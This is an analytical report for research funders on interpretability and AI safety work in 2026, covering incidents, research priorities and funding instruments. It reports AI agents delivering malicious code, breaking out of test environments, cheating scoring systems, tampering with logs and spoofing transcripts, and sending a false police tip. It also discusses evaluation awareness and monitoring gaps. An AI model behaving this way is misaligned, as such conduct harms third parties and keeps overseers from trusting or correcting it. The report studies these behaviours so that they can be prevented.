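Järviniemi and colleagues relied heavily on written reasoning and answers to questions, and they acknowledge that both come from the model under investigation. They also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Opus 5's rate is far below the 31% in Anthropic's simulation, but Anthropic counted any severely harmful action and used an automated tester that tried to provoke one. Incident replicas are therefore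 better for comparing models within one test than for estimating a rate in real use.

Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer Claude models did better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). In AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while its successors raised it much more often. Interpretability researchers could suppress this awareness in Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, as Anthropic did in Sonnet 4.5, and repeat the scenarios. That would help show whether the new training had worked, which reading more transcripts probably can't.

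UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that by 1 October AISI had introduced tighter internet controls and live monitoring and could resume most of its work. AISI also turned the incident into a test for other developers' models and ran it on GPT-6 Astra before that model was released.

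### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR says the report notes everything OpenAI removed that was important to the report's conclusions.

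About 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another shared an unsanctioned message board. According to Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), within four hours the agents had found a universal way to cheat on the test, and they then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* counts more than 70,000 messages and 700 participants in the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents' main motive was to learn how the scoring worked.

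That account of motive is reconstructed from the agents' actions, messages and written reasoning. Messages that agents exchanged to get work done are probably better evidence than answers to an investigator's questions. But hundreds of agents reading the same board can copy an explanation from one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 700 independent accounts would be. Some agents also tried to tamper with logs, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed.

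Researchers could use activations as a partly independent check. Roughly 500 agents used the board without joining the attack. Researchers could compare these agents' internal representations with those of the participants at the moment each agent learned of the plan. Some of the 500 may never have had a chance to join, so the comparison would have to exclude them. Only OpenAI could do this work or let others do it.

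Anthropic has tested one possible cause on its own models, using a simplified simulation of the attack. None of its production models carried out the simulated attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained in ways that encourage exploiting flaws in scoring carried it out in 38% of runs. Such training is therefore a plausible cause of the Hugging Face attack, though the result doesn't show how OpenAI's agents acquired the behaviour.

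### What incidents offer and what they miss

Unlike an experiment with a planted goal, an incident gives researchers a fault that nobody designed, along with the setting that produced it. An incident can also lead a developer to give outside researchers more access. Anthropic published the full Mythos 5 transcript for others to analyse, and gave METR wide access to its records and staff for an initial eight weeks. A foundation that wants to fund outside work on a leading model may find access easiest to negotiate after an incident. Studying incidents also suits teams that want results within months, as Anthropic's interpretability team now does.

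However, the incidents that reach a manager's desk are a biased sample. Their number is roughly

published incidents = N × p × d × r

where N is the number of uses, p the chance of an incident in each, d the share that someone detects and r the share of those that the company publishes. Suppose one company's agents cause 10 incidents a year, and it detects and publishes nine. Another's cause 40, of which it detects four and publishes two. Ranking by published incidents would put the careful company first and give both a reason to look less closely.

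Allocating research by incidents depends on detecting them, and the 2026 cases show that some are missed at first. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that two of the organisations Anthropic contacted had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic had found its three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a batch. In August, the company found a fourth incident in that batch, from January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally put its practice target out of reach and tried eight times to give up. When the command to give up failed, it entered a stranger's computer.

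Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious. However, the first stage of the scan looked for signs of internet access, so it would not have caught a model that quietly weakened code on an isolated internal machine.

The sample also overrepresents failures that are easy to detect. Anthropic reports that none of the models in its four incidents tried to conceal evidence, but a model that concealed its actions well would be much less likely to appear on such a list. A manager who allocates all research by incidents could therefore come to understand reckless agents very well without understanding deceptive ones at all.

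Allocating by incidents also means that research starts late. Anthropic's pre-release tests gave no warning of the behaviour, and by the time the September assessment appeared, the company already had newer models. The work on Mythos 5 kept its value because the researchers turned it into tests for those models. Waiting for an incident is tolerable when the malicious software disappears within an hour and the harm is small. It cannot protect against a catastrophic first failure, because no earlier incident would have prompted the research.

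Sometimes the best response to an incident is to fix something other than the model. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Isolation should therefore come first, but it doesn't remove a model's tendency to try to cross the boundary of its test environment. In simulated coding tasks unrelated to security, Mythos 5 tried to do so in about 60% of runs.

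### Near misses

Companies can offset some of this bias by reporting near misses, in which a model did something it shouldn't have but caused little harm. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds, all with minimal real-world impact, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites and working around restrictions to reach data that required a fee. Anthropic published the report as part of an effort to disclose such behaviour more often than it does through system cards and risk reports.

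In one incident, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department an invented tip about an unsolved homicide while performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Haiku 4.5 is a small and fairly old model that no ranking by capability would have put near the top. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the police system flagged the tip, dated 18 July, as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic has turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

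Near misses are useful partly because they are more common than serious incidents. A fall in serious incidents from two a year to one could easily be luck, but a fall in near misses from 200 to 100 is very unlikely to be, because chance typically moves a count of 200 by about 14. A manager can therefore see within months whether a repair is working, provided detection and reporting haven't changed.

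They don't remove the reporting bias, because the company still chooses what to look for and publish. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth, ideally through independent researchers who ask what motives drove the behaviour and how training produced them. Common definitions would also make companies' logs comparable.

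Mild failures may also have different causes from severe ones. Late in training, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5.1 both showed mild biased reasoning in about 2.5% of episodes. But in Anthropic's tests for the severe form, Opus 4.6 was among the worst models and Mythos 5.1 was the best. The mild rates alone would have given no reason to study one model over the other. Before treating a near miss as a warning of something worse, researchers should check whether a change that reduces the mild behaviour also reduces the severe one.

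## Dividing effort between near-term safety work and basic science

An interpretability team may be able to explain a recent break-in within a few weeks. Working out how neural networks form goals could take the same team ten years, but might help with every later model. The team's director has to decide how soon its work should be useful, as well as which model to study.

For years, the teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic favoured long-term research, though both have since changed course. They wanted to reverse-engineer whole networks. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), as quoted by the LessWrong writer testingthewaters (2026) in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, compares this to turning a compiled program back into code that people can read. The paper expressed the hope that such work would explain known safety problems and perhaps anticipate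 those of models not yet built.

### Google DeepMind's change of course

Google DeepMind's team announced its change in December 2025. It now works backwards from the goal of making artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, turn out well. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk by the team's leader, describes how it narrows down the possible projects:

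1. List everything that might help.
2. Keep the problems that someone has to solve for AGI to go well.
3. Keep those where interpretability researchers have a comparative advantage.
4. Keep those that researchers can study on today's models.

The advantage comes partly from working with activations and partly from experience investigating why a model did something. If a company catches a model putting a serious security hole into its monitoring code, the model could be sabotaging the company or merely confused. Nanda expects no proper response unless someone can show rigorously what happened and why, and considers this an unusual but tractable problem for the field.

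The team's disappointing year with sparse autoencoders led to the change, as did Anthropic's success in making Claude Sonnet 4.5 less aware of being tested. Anthropic only had to subtract one set of activations from another, and according to Nanda, the ambition to reverse-engineer whole networks had contributed nothing useful to that result. Better models had also made such work possible, because a year earlier there was little evaluation awareness to study.

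The team stopped aiming for a complete explanation and gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. It still considers them useful for suggesting hypotheses, but not enough to justify the effort the field was putting into them. It kept exploratory research, in which researchers follow their curiosity for a set period, ideally two weeks, and then look for a measurable task to test whether they have found something true and useful. If they can't find one, the team advises extending the period at most once. Nanda's group has explored transcripts from Gemini 3's training in this way and found plenty of strange behaviour.

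*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting with simple tools such as prompting, steering and probes. The team thinks these have been surprisingly useful, but still considers developing better tools a high priority.

### Anthropic's change of course

Anthropic announced its own change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey's first reasons for it are that Anthropic needs to explain misbehaviour, catch it during training and use, and predict how training will affect future models. Anthropic worries that written reasoning will reveal less as models improve. The year's security incidents also created a need for investigations and for explanations the public can follow.

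DeepMind's case rested more than Anthropic's on how little the old programme had delivered. This difference matters to a funder because if whole networks turned out to be readable, DeepMind would lose much of its reason for leaving the programme, but Anthropic would still have incidents to investigate.

Anthropic's team has moved away from breaking whole networks into components and describing how those components interact. It still does basic science on how models think and how they generalise from their training, now at several levels of abstraction. For example, Anthropic's research page includes a study of how concepts of emotion function inside a language model.

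The team has also continued to improve its tools. In October, Anthropic described a better version of the Jacobian lens, which lists words that an activation tends to make a model say. The original averages its measurements over many positions in a text with equal weight, although some contribute mostly noise. The new version sorts activations into groups, calculates a matrix J_c for each group c, and combines them:

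J = Σ_c w_c J_c

The learned weights w_c mostly discard the groups that give poor readings. The result is still one matrix per layer, so users of the old lens can swap in the new one. In Anthropic's tests, the new lens revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. Incident investigators could use it immediately, so the same project can count as both basic research and near-term safety work.

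Despite its new priorities, Anthropic says white-box methods aren't yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence, according to 新浪网's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese summary of the announcement. The company uses them to catch problems that other monitoring might miss.

The two teams also explore differently. DeepMind's team wants a measurable task to keep research on course. Lindsey finds such tasks useful for checking final results but not very helpful along the way, and prefers to experiment freely with a puzzling behaviour until its cause is clear. DeepMind's team acknowledges that Lindsey's group has been unusually successful with this approach, but doubts that most researchers could safely copy it.

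### Discoveries that nobody could have justified in advance

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to DeepMind's reasoning in a comment on its announcement. Ngo thinks asking how each project will have an impact steers people away from important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity. In what Ngo calls a provocative version of the argument, it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Ngo's example is Newton, who would have struggled to predict how mechanics would change the world, especially before inventing it. Requiring the work to be useful within ten years would have made matters worse.

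Ngo also complains that many safety researchers now attempt only marginal improvements and have given up on trying to solve the whole problem. Ngo considers DeepMind's approach more principled than most such work, but still a step toward attempting only marginal improvements.

Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress is incremental, and that many researchers sincerely believe such work can reduce the risk a great deal. The first point is probably true, but most of the value could still come from rare exceptions, as it would if one discovery in a hundred were worth more than the other 99 together. Newton is a biased example, though, because we have forgotten most of the curious people who found nothing.

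A funder can deal with some of this uncertainty by backing several projects. If each project has a 5% chance of a major discovery, ten independent projects have about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of producing at least one. This favours funders who can support many groups and accept that most will fail. A laboratory with one small team is less able to spread its effort this way.

DeepMind's own favourite example also gives Ngo some support, because basic science was useful there even if complete reverse engineering wasn't. Subtracting activations works because networks often represent concepts as directions. In 2013, researchers studying small language networks found that subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gave something close to "queen". Nobody could have justified that work by its use in auditing a chatbot that recognises tests.

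DeepMind's team accepts that basic science may produce rarer but larger successes, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. They want part of the field to continue with it, but they argue that curiosity-driven work appeals to researchers so much that there is probably too much of it, so an additional researcher should do something more practical.

That claim is weaker now than when they made it. *Reverse engineering*, a page of the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), estimated that the equivalent of 100–200 people worked full time on the subject. This is a small number for a science, and Anthropic has since moved its team's main effort elsewhere. An additional basic researcher becomes more valuable as more laboratories follow DeepMind's advice.

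### Goodfire's bet

The interpretability company Goodfire is betting that the field gave up too soon on understanding whole networks. If Cammarata is right that most neurons have a function people can understand, researchers can follow data directly through the neurons and circuits, while AI agents run large-scale experiments to test each explanation. An improved version of an old image model is the first non-trivial network that Cammarata feels able to "mostly understand".

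OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during the company's talks with Goodfire, according to The Information.

testingthewaters praises the research but regrets that nobody knows whether it applies to the unpublished designs of the leading laboratories. At least some of it probably does, in that writer's view, perhaps until fully recurrent networks become the norm. There is also a question about unusual inputs. People wanted to reverse-engineer models largely because models do unexpected things in new situations. A description that predicts a neuron's activity on ordinary web text might fail in the middle of an agent's attack on a server, which is where an investigator would need it. Goodfire could test this by writing descriptions from ordinary text and scoring them on transcripts of misbehaviour.

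### The case for spending less on mechanistic work

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, doubts that mechanistic interpretability will succeed. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) call for giving the field fewer resources and advise planning on the assumption that it will fail, though they don't want all exploration to stop.

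They argue that AI models are complex systems, whose behaviour comes from countless weak interactions. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following every molecule, and psychologists don't explain a decision neuron by neuron. A leading model's parameters take up terabytes, while a paragraph that a person can keep in mind takes up about a kilobyte, a billionth of a terabyte. If a model could be explained that briefly, it probably wouldn't need to be so large. Shortening the explanation also removes the rare cases, where much of the danger lies.

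The AI Frontiers article also lists results that later disappointed. In 2020, researchers randomised some of a model's layers and found that one method for highlighting the parts of an image that influenced the model still gave nearly the same pictures. A 2021 study found a convincing pattern in what activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern vanished on another dataset. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months identifying the neurons behind one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. When the team slightly changed the task's format, those neurons explained less of the model's performance.

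Hendrycks prefers representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons and then strengthens or suppresses them. Hendrycks helped develop the method and reports using it to make models more honest and to remove dangerous knowledge. Probes and steering belong to the same broad family, so Hendrycks is arguing for a different kind of interpretability. This position is close to that of DeepMind's team, which now recommends probes and steering. When the team announced its change, Hendrycks thanked Nanda for being open about it and called the outcome entirely foreseeable.

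Cammarata's work attributes much of the poor record to badly designed networks and weak tools. This might explain some of the disappointments with neurons, but not why so many methods passed for discoveries before anyone ran a proper control.

The argument about length, though strong against explaining a whole model, is weak against explaining a single fault. Anthropic could give the likely cause of Claude Opus 4.6's unexpected replies in Russian in one sentence, without explaining anything else about the model.

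The weather comparison is also a weaker objection than it seems. Forecasters calculate how air, heat and moisture move between the cells of a grid rather than following molecules, and they had to discover which level of detail worked. Anthropic's decision to study models at several levels of abstraction is a reasonable response to the same problem.

Representation engineering has had failures too. In AuditBench, for example, steering towards honesty did more harm than good. Hendrycks is right that mechanistic work should be judged on its record, but representation engineering should be judged the same way.

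### How much time is left

DeepMind's recommendation depends openly on the view that AGI may arrive fairly soon. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a near-term project would produce results in one year and a basic project in eight. Each year there is a chance q that AI becomes so capable that any later results come too late. To be equally worthwhile, the basic project needs an expected benefit that is larger by a factor of

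1 / (1 − q)⁷

| Chance each year that time runs out (q) | How much larger the basic project's benefit must be |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.4 times |
| 20% | 4.8 times |
| 40% | 36 times |

Someone who believes the 5% figure should fund a lot of basic science. At 40%, even someone who believes in rare breakthroughs would struggle to justify an eight-year project. The factors are probably somewhat too high, because late results may still be useful and long projects often produce some results before they finish.

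DeepMind's team concedes that the case for basic research on deep learning would be stronger if AGI turned out very different from today's language models. But it expects the first truly dangerous systems to be fairly similar to them, and points out that much of the existing work on mechanisms doesn't transfer well anyway.

### Whether partial understanding is useful

Amodei hopes that better interpretability will help people set bounds on the errors an AI system could make. A bank that wants such a bound has to know that nothing in the model can cause a worse error, which requires understanding nearly all of the model. The rare cases that Hendrycks worries about could invalidate the bound. Anyone who thinks safety depends on such guarantees should either fund a serious attempt at complete understanding or pursue safety by other means.

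Finding the cause of a known fault, or proving that a particular model tried to deceive its developer, requires much less than a complete understanding of the model. DeepMind's team argues that the field's practical successes have all come from highly incomplete understanding, and the evidence since then supports this. Near-term projects are already worth funding for someone who wants more successes of that kind.

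### Research by AI agents

Both sides would have to revise their estimates if AI agents could do most of the research. Evidence from 2026 is encouraging for small, repetitive jobs. Agents wrote neuron descriptions for Goodfire, and 新浪网 reports that Anthropic's agents have made early progress in locating the parts of a model involved in alignment problems.

Agents have done worse when they had to decide what to look for. In Anthropic's audits without training data, they found the planted motive at most 15% of the time.

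*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) proposes a more complete system. A specialist such as a doctor could ask about a model's behaviour, receive an explanation in medical terms and order a correction, without knowing how the model works. The paper is a research plan that divides the problem into eight questions, so it doesn't provide evidence that agents can do the work.

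Goodfire's programme would hardly be possible without automation. If a model has ten million neurons and a person needs ten minutes to describe each, describing them all would take about 1.7 million hours, or more than 800 working years. Agents could do this in parallel, and a person could then check a random sample of 1,000 descriptions in about a month. That would be enough to estimate the overall error rate to within about three percentage points, but the sample could easily miss the few neurons that matter most for safety.

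Other research will speed up less. Suppose agents make four-fifths of a project ten times faster, but people still need as long as before to choose the question, get access to the model and judge the result. The total time falls to 0.2 + 0.8/10, or 28% of the original, so the project is about 3.6 times faster. Even if the agents' part took no time, the project would be only five times faster.

A funder who expects agents to improve quickly can postpone large, routine projects, because the same money will buy more later. The funder should still pay for test models with planted faults now, because researchers need cases with known answers to check whether agents' explanations are right. Those cases will be useful whichever approach succeeds.

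### Results that should change the division

| Result | How a funder should respond |
|---|---|
| An outside group repeats Goodfire's findings on a leading laboratory's own model, and the descriptions hold up on unusual inputs | Put more into explaining whole networks |
| A mechanistic explanation predicts a serious failure that probes and behavioural tests missed | Put more into mechanistic work, including basic science |
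| A white-box monitor catches real misbehaviour that text-based monitors miss, with few false alarms | Put more into near-term monitoring |
| Neuron descriptions fail on text unlike the examples used to write them | Put less into explaining whole networks and more into near-term work |
| Prompting, probes and steering keep matching mechanistic methods on tests that both sides accepted beforehand | Put less into mechanistic work |
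| Agents find planted goals in most attempts, without training data and on unfamiliar models | Fund more ambitious projects, with people checking the results |

The funder should choose the test and the passing score before seeing any results. For the auditing agents, one option is to build 20 models with different hidden goals and require an agent to identify at least ten of the goals. An agent whose true success rate was still 15% per model would pass by luck less than once in a thousand tries.

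## Who pays for the research and on what terms

Once a funder has decided how to divide its effort, it still needs researchers who can do the work. To study an unreleased model, they also need the developer's permission, which usually comes with conditions. Laboratories, companies, governments and foundations can therefore get quite different research for the same amount of money.

### Laboratories

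A laboratory can assign its own staff to a model that is still in training, save copies along the way, and change the training when they find a fault. It also chooses its own questions, so Anthropic's interpretability team could change direction without persuading a grant panel. This freedom also means that nobody outside a laboratory can stop it from dropping a project that matters more to the public than to the company.

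Other funders need to know what the laboratories are already doing, because it affects how much their own grants would add. A foundation that wants to support work on unwritten reasoning should ask each leading laboratory how many people and how much computing time it devotes to the problem.

Developers also pay for outside research. The AI Safety Fund, which leading developers and philanthropies set up in late 2023, has over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Its grants have supported work such as tests of AI agents' hacking skills, so safety funding doesn't necessarily go to interpretability. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's own service for training models, to support safety research on open models.

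### Goodfire and its investors

Specialised companies can raise more than most grant programmes offer. Goodfire raised $50 million in its first large funding round, when it was less than a year old, with Anthropic among the investors (*Announcing our $50M Series A*). In February 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion (SiliconANGLE, *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform*, 2026). The two rounds total more than five times the UK government's main alignment fund, although Goodfire also has to use the money to build and sell a product.

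OpenAI then explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, about four times that valuation. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that the talks took place while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand the summer's security breaches. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could be more valuable in another role.

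An independent company can use its tools on different developers' models. In September 2026, Ai2, a nonprofit that publishes its models' training data as well as their parameters, described how one such company, Goodfire, had used these materials. Goodfire predicted how a round of training would change a model's behaviour, traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples, and tested repairs that kept the training's other benefits. It could not have traced the behaviour to those examples from the parameters alone. A public funder could get more interpretability research by paying for fully open models like these than by paying another team to study a partly open one.

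Investors expect a return, which is a weakness of this kind of funding. A tool that helps developers debug their training has obvious customers, but fewer customers would buy evidence that their own products are unsafe. Public funders may have to pay for that evidence.

### The UK's Alignment Project

The largest government programme described here is British. *The Alignment Project*, from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that the first round gave over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The average grant was therefore about £450,000. Interpretability is one part of the alignment research this money funds.

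The UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* describes the selection process. Researchers anywhere in the world could submit a short expression of interest. Shortlisted applicants had four weeks to improve their proposals with an adviser, and a panel that didn't include the advisers then assessed the proposals. The criteria were whether each proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team could deliver it with the resources requested. Most projects were to last 6–24 months.

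These criteria are sensible, but the one on innovation could penalise replications because it requires originality beyond "incremental improvements to existing work". A proposal to check Goodfire's claim that most neurons in a Qwen model have one main function might score badly, although few results in the field would be more useful to confirm or refute. A fund could reserve some of its money for replications and judge them on rigour alone.

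The payment terms also favour applicants with cash reserves. The fund normally pays monthly in arrears, after the team has submitted a progress report. A team with a £300,000 grant for one year spends £25,000 a month, so if the first payment arrives two months after work starts, it needs £50,000 in hand. A university can manage that more easily than three independent researchers. The fund allows one payment in advance in exceptional cases.

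AISI's interpretability agenda includes "eliciting bad contexts", which means trying to use a model's internals to construct situations in which it would behave maliciously. If this worked, a developer could train and test the model on those situations before they arose in real use. AISI also suggests combining lie detectors with deliberate interrogation, so that questions target a specific claim while a probe reads the activations. Both ideas suit a public funder, since they could help every developer and no single developer has to pay for them.

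Public money can be unpredictable. In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* said a second funding round was due to open. The UK AI Security Institute now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. A group that had hired people in expectation of the second round would have been short of money.

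### Proposals in the United States and Singapore

The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* makes three recommendations to the US government:

- Name interpretability as a strategic priority in the national plan for AI research, and fund it through grants, prizes, tax credits and promises to buy successful tools.
- Sign research agreements under which government specialists look for national security weaknesses in AI systems, and interpretability researchers help to repair them.
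- Prefer more interpretable systems in government purchasing, especially for high-stakes uses.

The research agreements would draw on knowledge of threats that only a government has. Officials can't describe these threats in a public call for proposals, so a foundation could not easily run the same project.

A purchasing preference for interpretable systems is harder to put into practice. An agency would count poor understanding of a system as part of its cost. It might, for example, add $2 million to a $10 million bid for an opaque system and choose an $11 million bid for a more interpretable one. By the memo's own account, nobody has a good way to rank systems by how well they are understood. Until someone does, a vendor could win the preference by employing a well-known interpretability team that has never studied the system on sale.

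The memo also explains how a priority gets funded. Once it is in the plan, the White House budget office can tell agencies to follow it, the agencies draft budget requests, Congress appropriates funds, and the agencies can then offer grants. In July 2025, the White House called for funding similar to the UK's, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. That call comes near the beginning of the process, so a research group should not count on it as it would a grant.

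Governments can also coordinate their choices. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) presents priorities from more than 100 contributors in 13 countries, including the United States and China. The executive summary arranges them by problem and doesn't single out interpretability. The problems it lists as critical include designing evaluations that still work when a model recognises a test, and verifying oversight that companies have delegated to AI. White-box methods could help with both, but would have to compete with other approaches.

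According to the document, existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives to use them. This is a good reason for a government to spend some of its safety budget on inspectors and enforcing good practice, rather than all of it on research.

### Foundations

Foundations can support work that has no customer and no place in a government's plans. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, planned to give $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas, and said it had substantially more available if the proposals were good enough. Applicants began by submitting only 300 words, so it took less effort for an unknown researcher to try.

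Seven of the 21 areas concerned model transparency. The foundation marked only one of them as a favourite, the use of white-box techniques for realistic tasks such as steering a model or finding inputs that make it misbehave. It put practical applications first because, it said, researchers had found few cases in which interpretability outperformed black-box methods. It still invited work on features, small experimental models and benchmarks, and it wanted to diversify beyond sparse autoencoders, then the most widely studied approach. DeepMind published disappointing results with autoencoders at about the same time, which suggests the foundation was right to diversify.

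The remark is still a fair starting point for a funder, but it is now incomplete. Black-box tools did best in AuditBench, but natural language autoencoders have since helped agents find a planted motive that other tools mostly missed.

Schmidt Sciences runs part of its programme as a contest. Its *AI Interpretability* describes red teams competing against blue teams over how to detect deceptive reasoning or communication in language models. The blue teams aren't told which deceptive behaviours they are looking for, so they can't adjust a method until it finds the right answer. The contest is for researchers in universities and nonprofits. Its focus includes models that defer too much to users or knowingly give harmful advice, problems that ordinary users already encounter.

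Schmidt Sciences' priorities for 2026 are broader. *The Science of Trustworthy AI* asks when interventions on features or circuits have advantages over ordinary training on behaviour. It also asks what evidence would justify relying on a lie detector in a deployment decision, and what would show that the detector wasn't reliable enough. A funder that includes these questions in its call can expect every proposal to answer them.

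### Working inside OpenAI

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Outsiders who want to study such problems, or the risks of models used inside a laboratory, have to be there during development.

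In September 2026, after Anthropic had pledged to admit embedded evaluators, Sam Altman promised such evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first participants.

Goodfire's part is the most directly about interpretability. According to OpenAI's statement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Goodfire will embed interpretability researchers and use its platform to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. They will monitor and debug training and work on alignment. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz welcomes the extra help but thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. That seems right, and it matters to funders because Goodfire may make OpenAI's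 models safer while giving outsiders little new evidence about how safe they are.

The other three organisations' work is closer to an outside assessment. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, setting its own priorities within an agreed scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. One of the team's four questions is whether the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable.

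Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives unusually full terms for its own six-week project:

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Access | A handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, with their raw chains of thought, selected tests and many past transcripts. OpenAI decides on requests for more. |
| Payment | None, but OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace. |
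| Staff | OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends. |
| Publication | Transluce controls the report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models must stay out of it. |
| Disputes | Transluce can appeal to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also receives the unredacted findings. |

Transluce says this is not employee-level access. Researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) make the same complaint about the whole programme. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the organisations can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards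 exist yet for this kind of assessment, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Restrictions on publication can make a good investigation almost useless to the public. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of a serious fault, and an investigation would find such a fault half the time and never raise a false alarm. If the investigators always publish what they find, a clean report should lower the public's estimate of the chance of a fault to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.8), or about 11%. If the developer could remove every bad finding without leaving a trace, every report would look clean, and the estimate should stay at 20%.

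The November agreements are better than that. Apollo and Transluce can both say publicly when restrictions have affected their conclusions, and Apollo says OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But a fault that appears only in an internal model would still be missing from Transluce's public report. A foundation that pays for this kind of work should insist on the right to explain what is missing and why.

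### Rules on disclosure

A government can learn something about closed models without negotiating access if companies disclose how they use interpretability before release. Amodei proposed such disclosure in 2025, and also meant it to let companies learn from one another and to show which of them were behaving responsibly.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and to state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. As enacted, it doesn't specifically require information about interpretability, so a developer could comply by describing behavioural tests.

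A rule requiring developers to disclose their interpretability work would have to be specific, because "We used interpretability in our assessment" could mean a month of work by 30 people or one probe on a hundred prompts. A useful disclosure would include the model version, the methods, the share of transcripts those methods covered and how they compared with black-box tools. Most importantly, it would report whether any result changed the release.

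Disclosure requirements can also discourage research. If a company has to publish every worrying result, it may prefer not to look for them. A regulator could reduce this risk by requiring a minimum amount of investigation, or by letting companies report uncertain findings to it in confidence.

### Choosing an instrument

| Instrument | Research it suits | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Basic science, replication and work on open models | The panel rewards a persuasive proposal, and the team has little reason to report that an idea failed |
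| Prize for a stated result | A goal that anyone can check | Teams without savings can't afford to enter |
| Blinded contest | Comparing rival methods on the same models | The hidden faults may be easier to find than natural ones |
| Promise to buy a tool | Turning a working method into a dependable product | The buyer specifies the wrong thing |
| Computing credits | Training tools and repeating experiments at scale | The team lacks staff, or the supplier's service doesn't expose activations |
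| Model access | Unreleased models, training and incidents | The developer narrows the scope or holds back results |
| Disclosure rule | Finding out what developers already do | Companies describe their methods and leave out weak results |

With a prize, the funder pays only for success, so the entrants bear the risk. If ten equally good teams compete for $1 million, each wins $100,000 on average. A team whose work would cost $300,000 would be unwise to enter unless it wanted to do the research anyway. A funder can deal with this by giving small grants to promising entrants first.

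Computing credits don't cover salaries, so they are worth most to a university group that has paid students but no chips. A group that needs to hire an engineer would do better with $50,000 in cash than with the same amount in credits, though the credits would probably cost the company less to provide.

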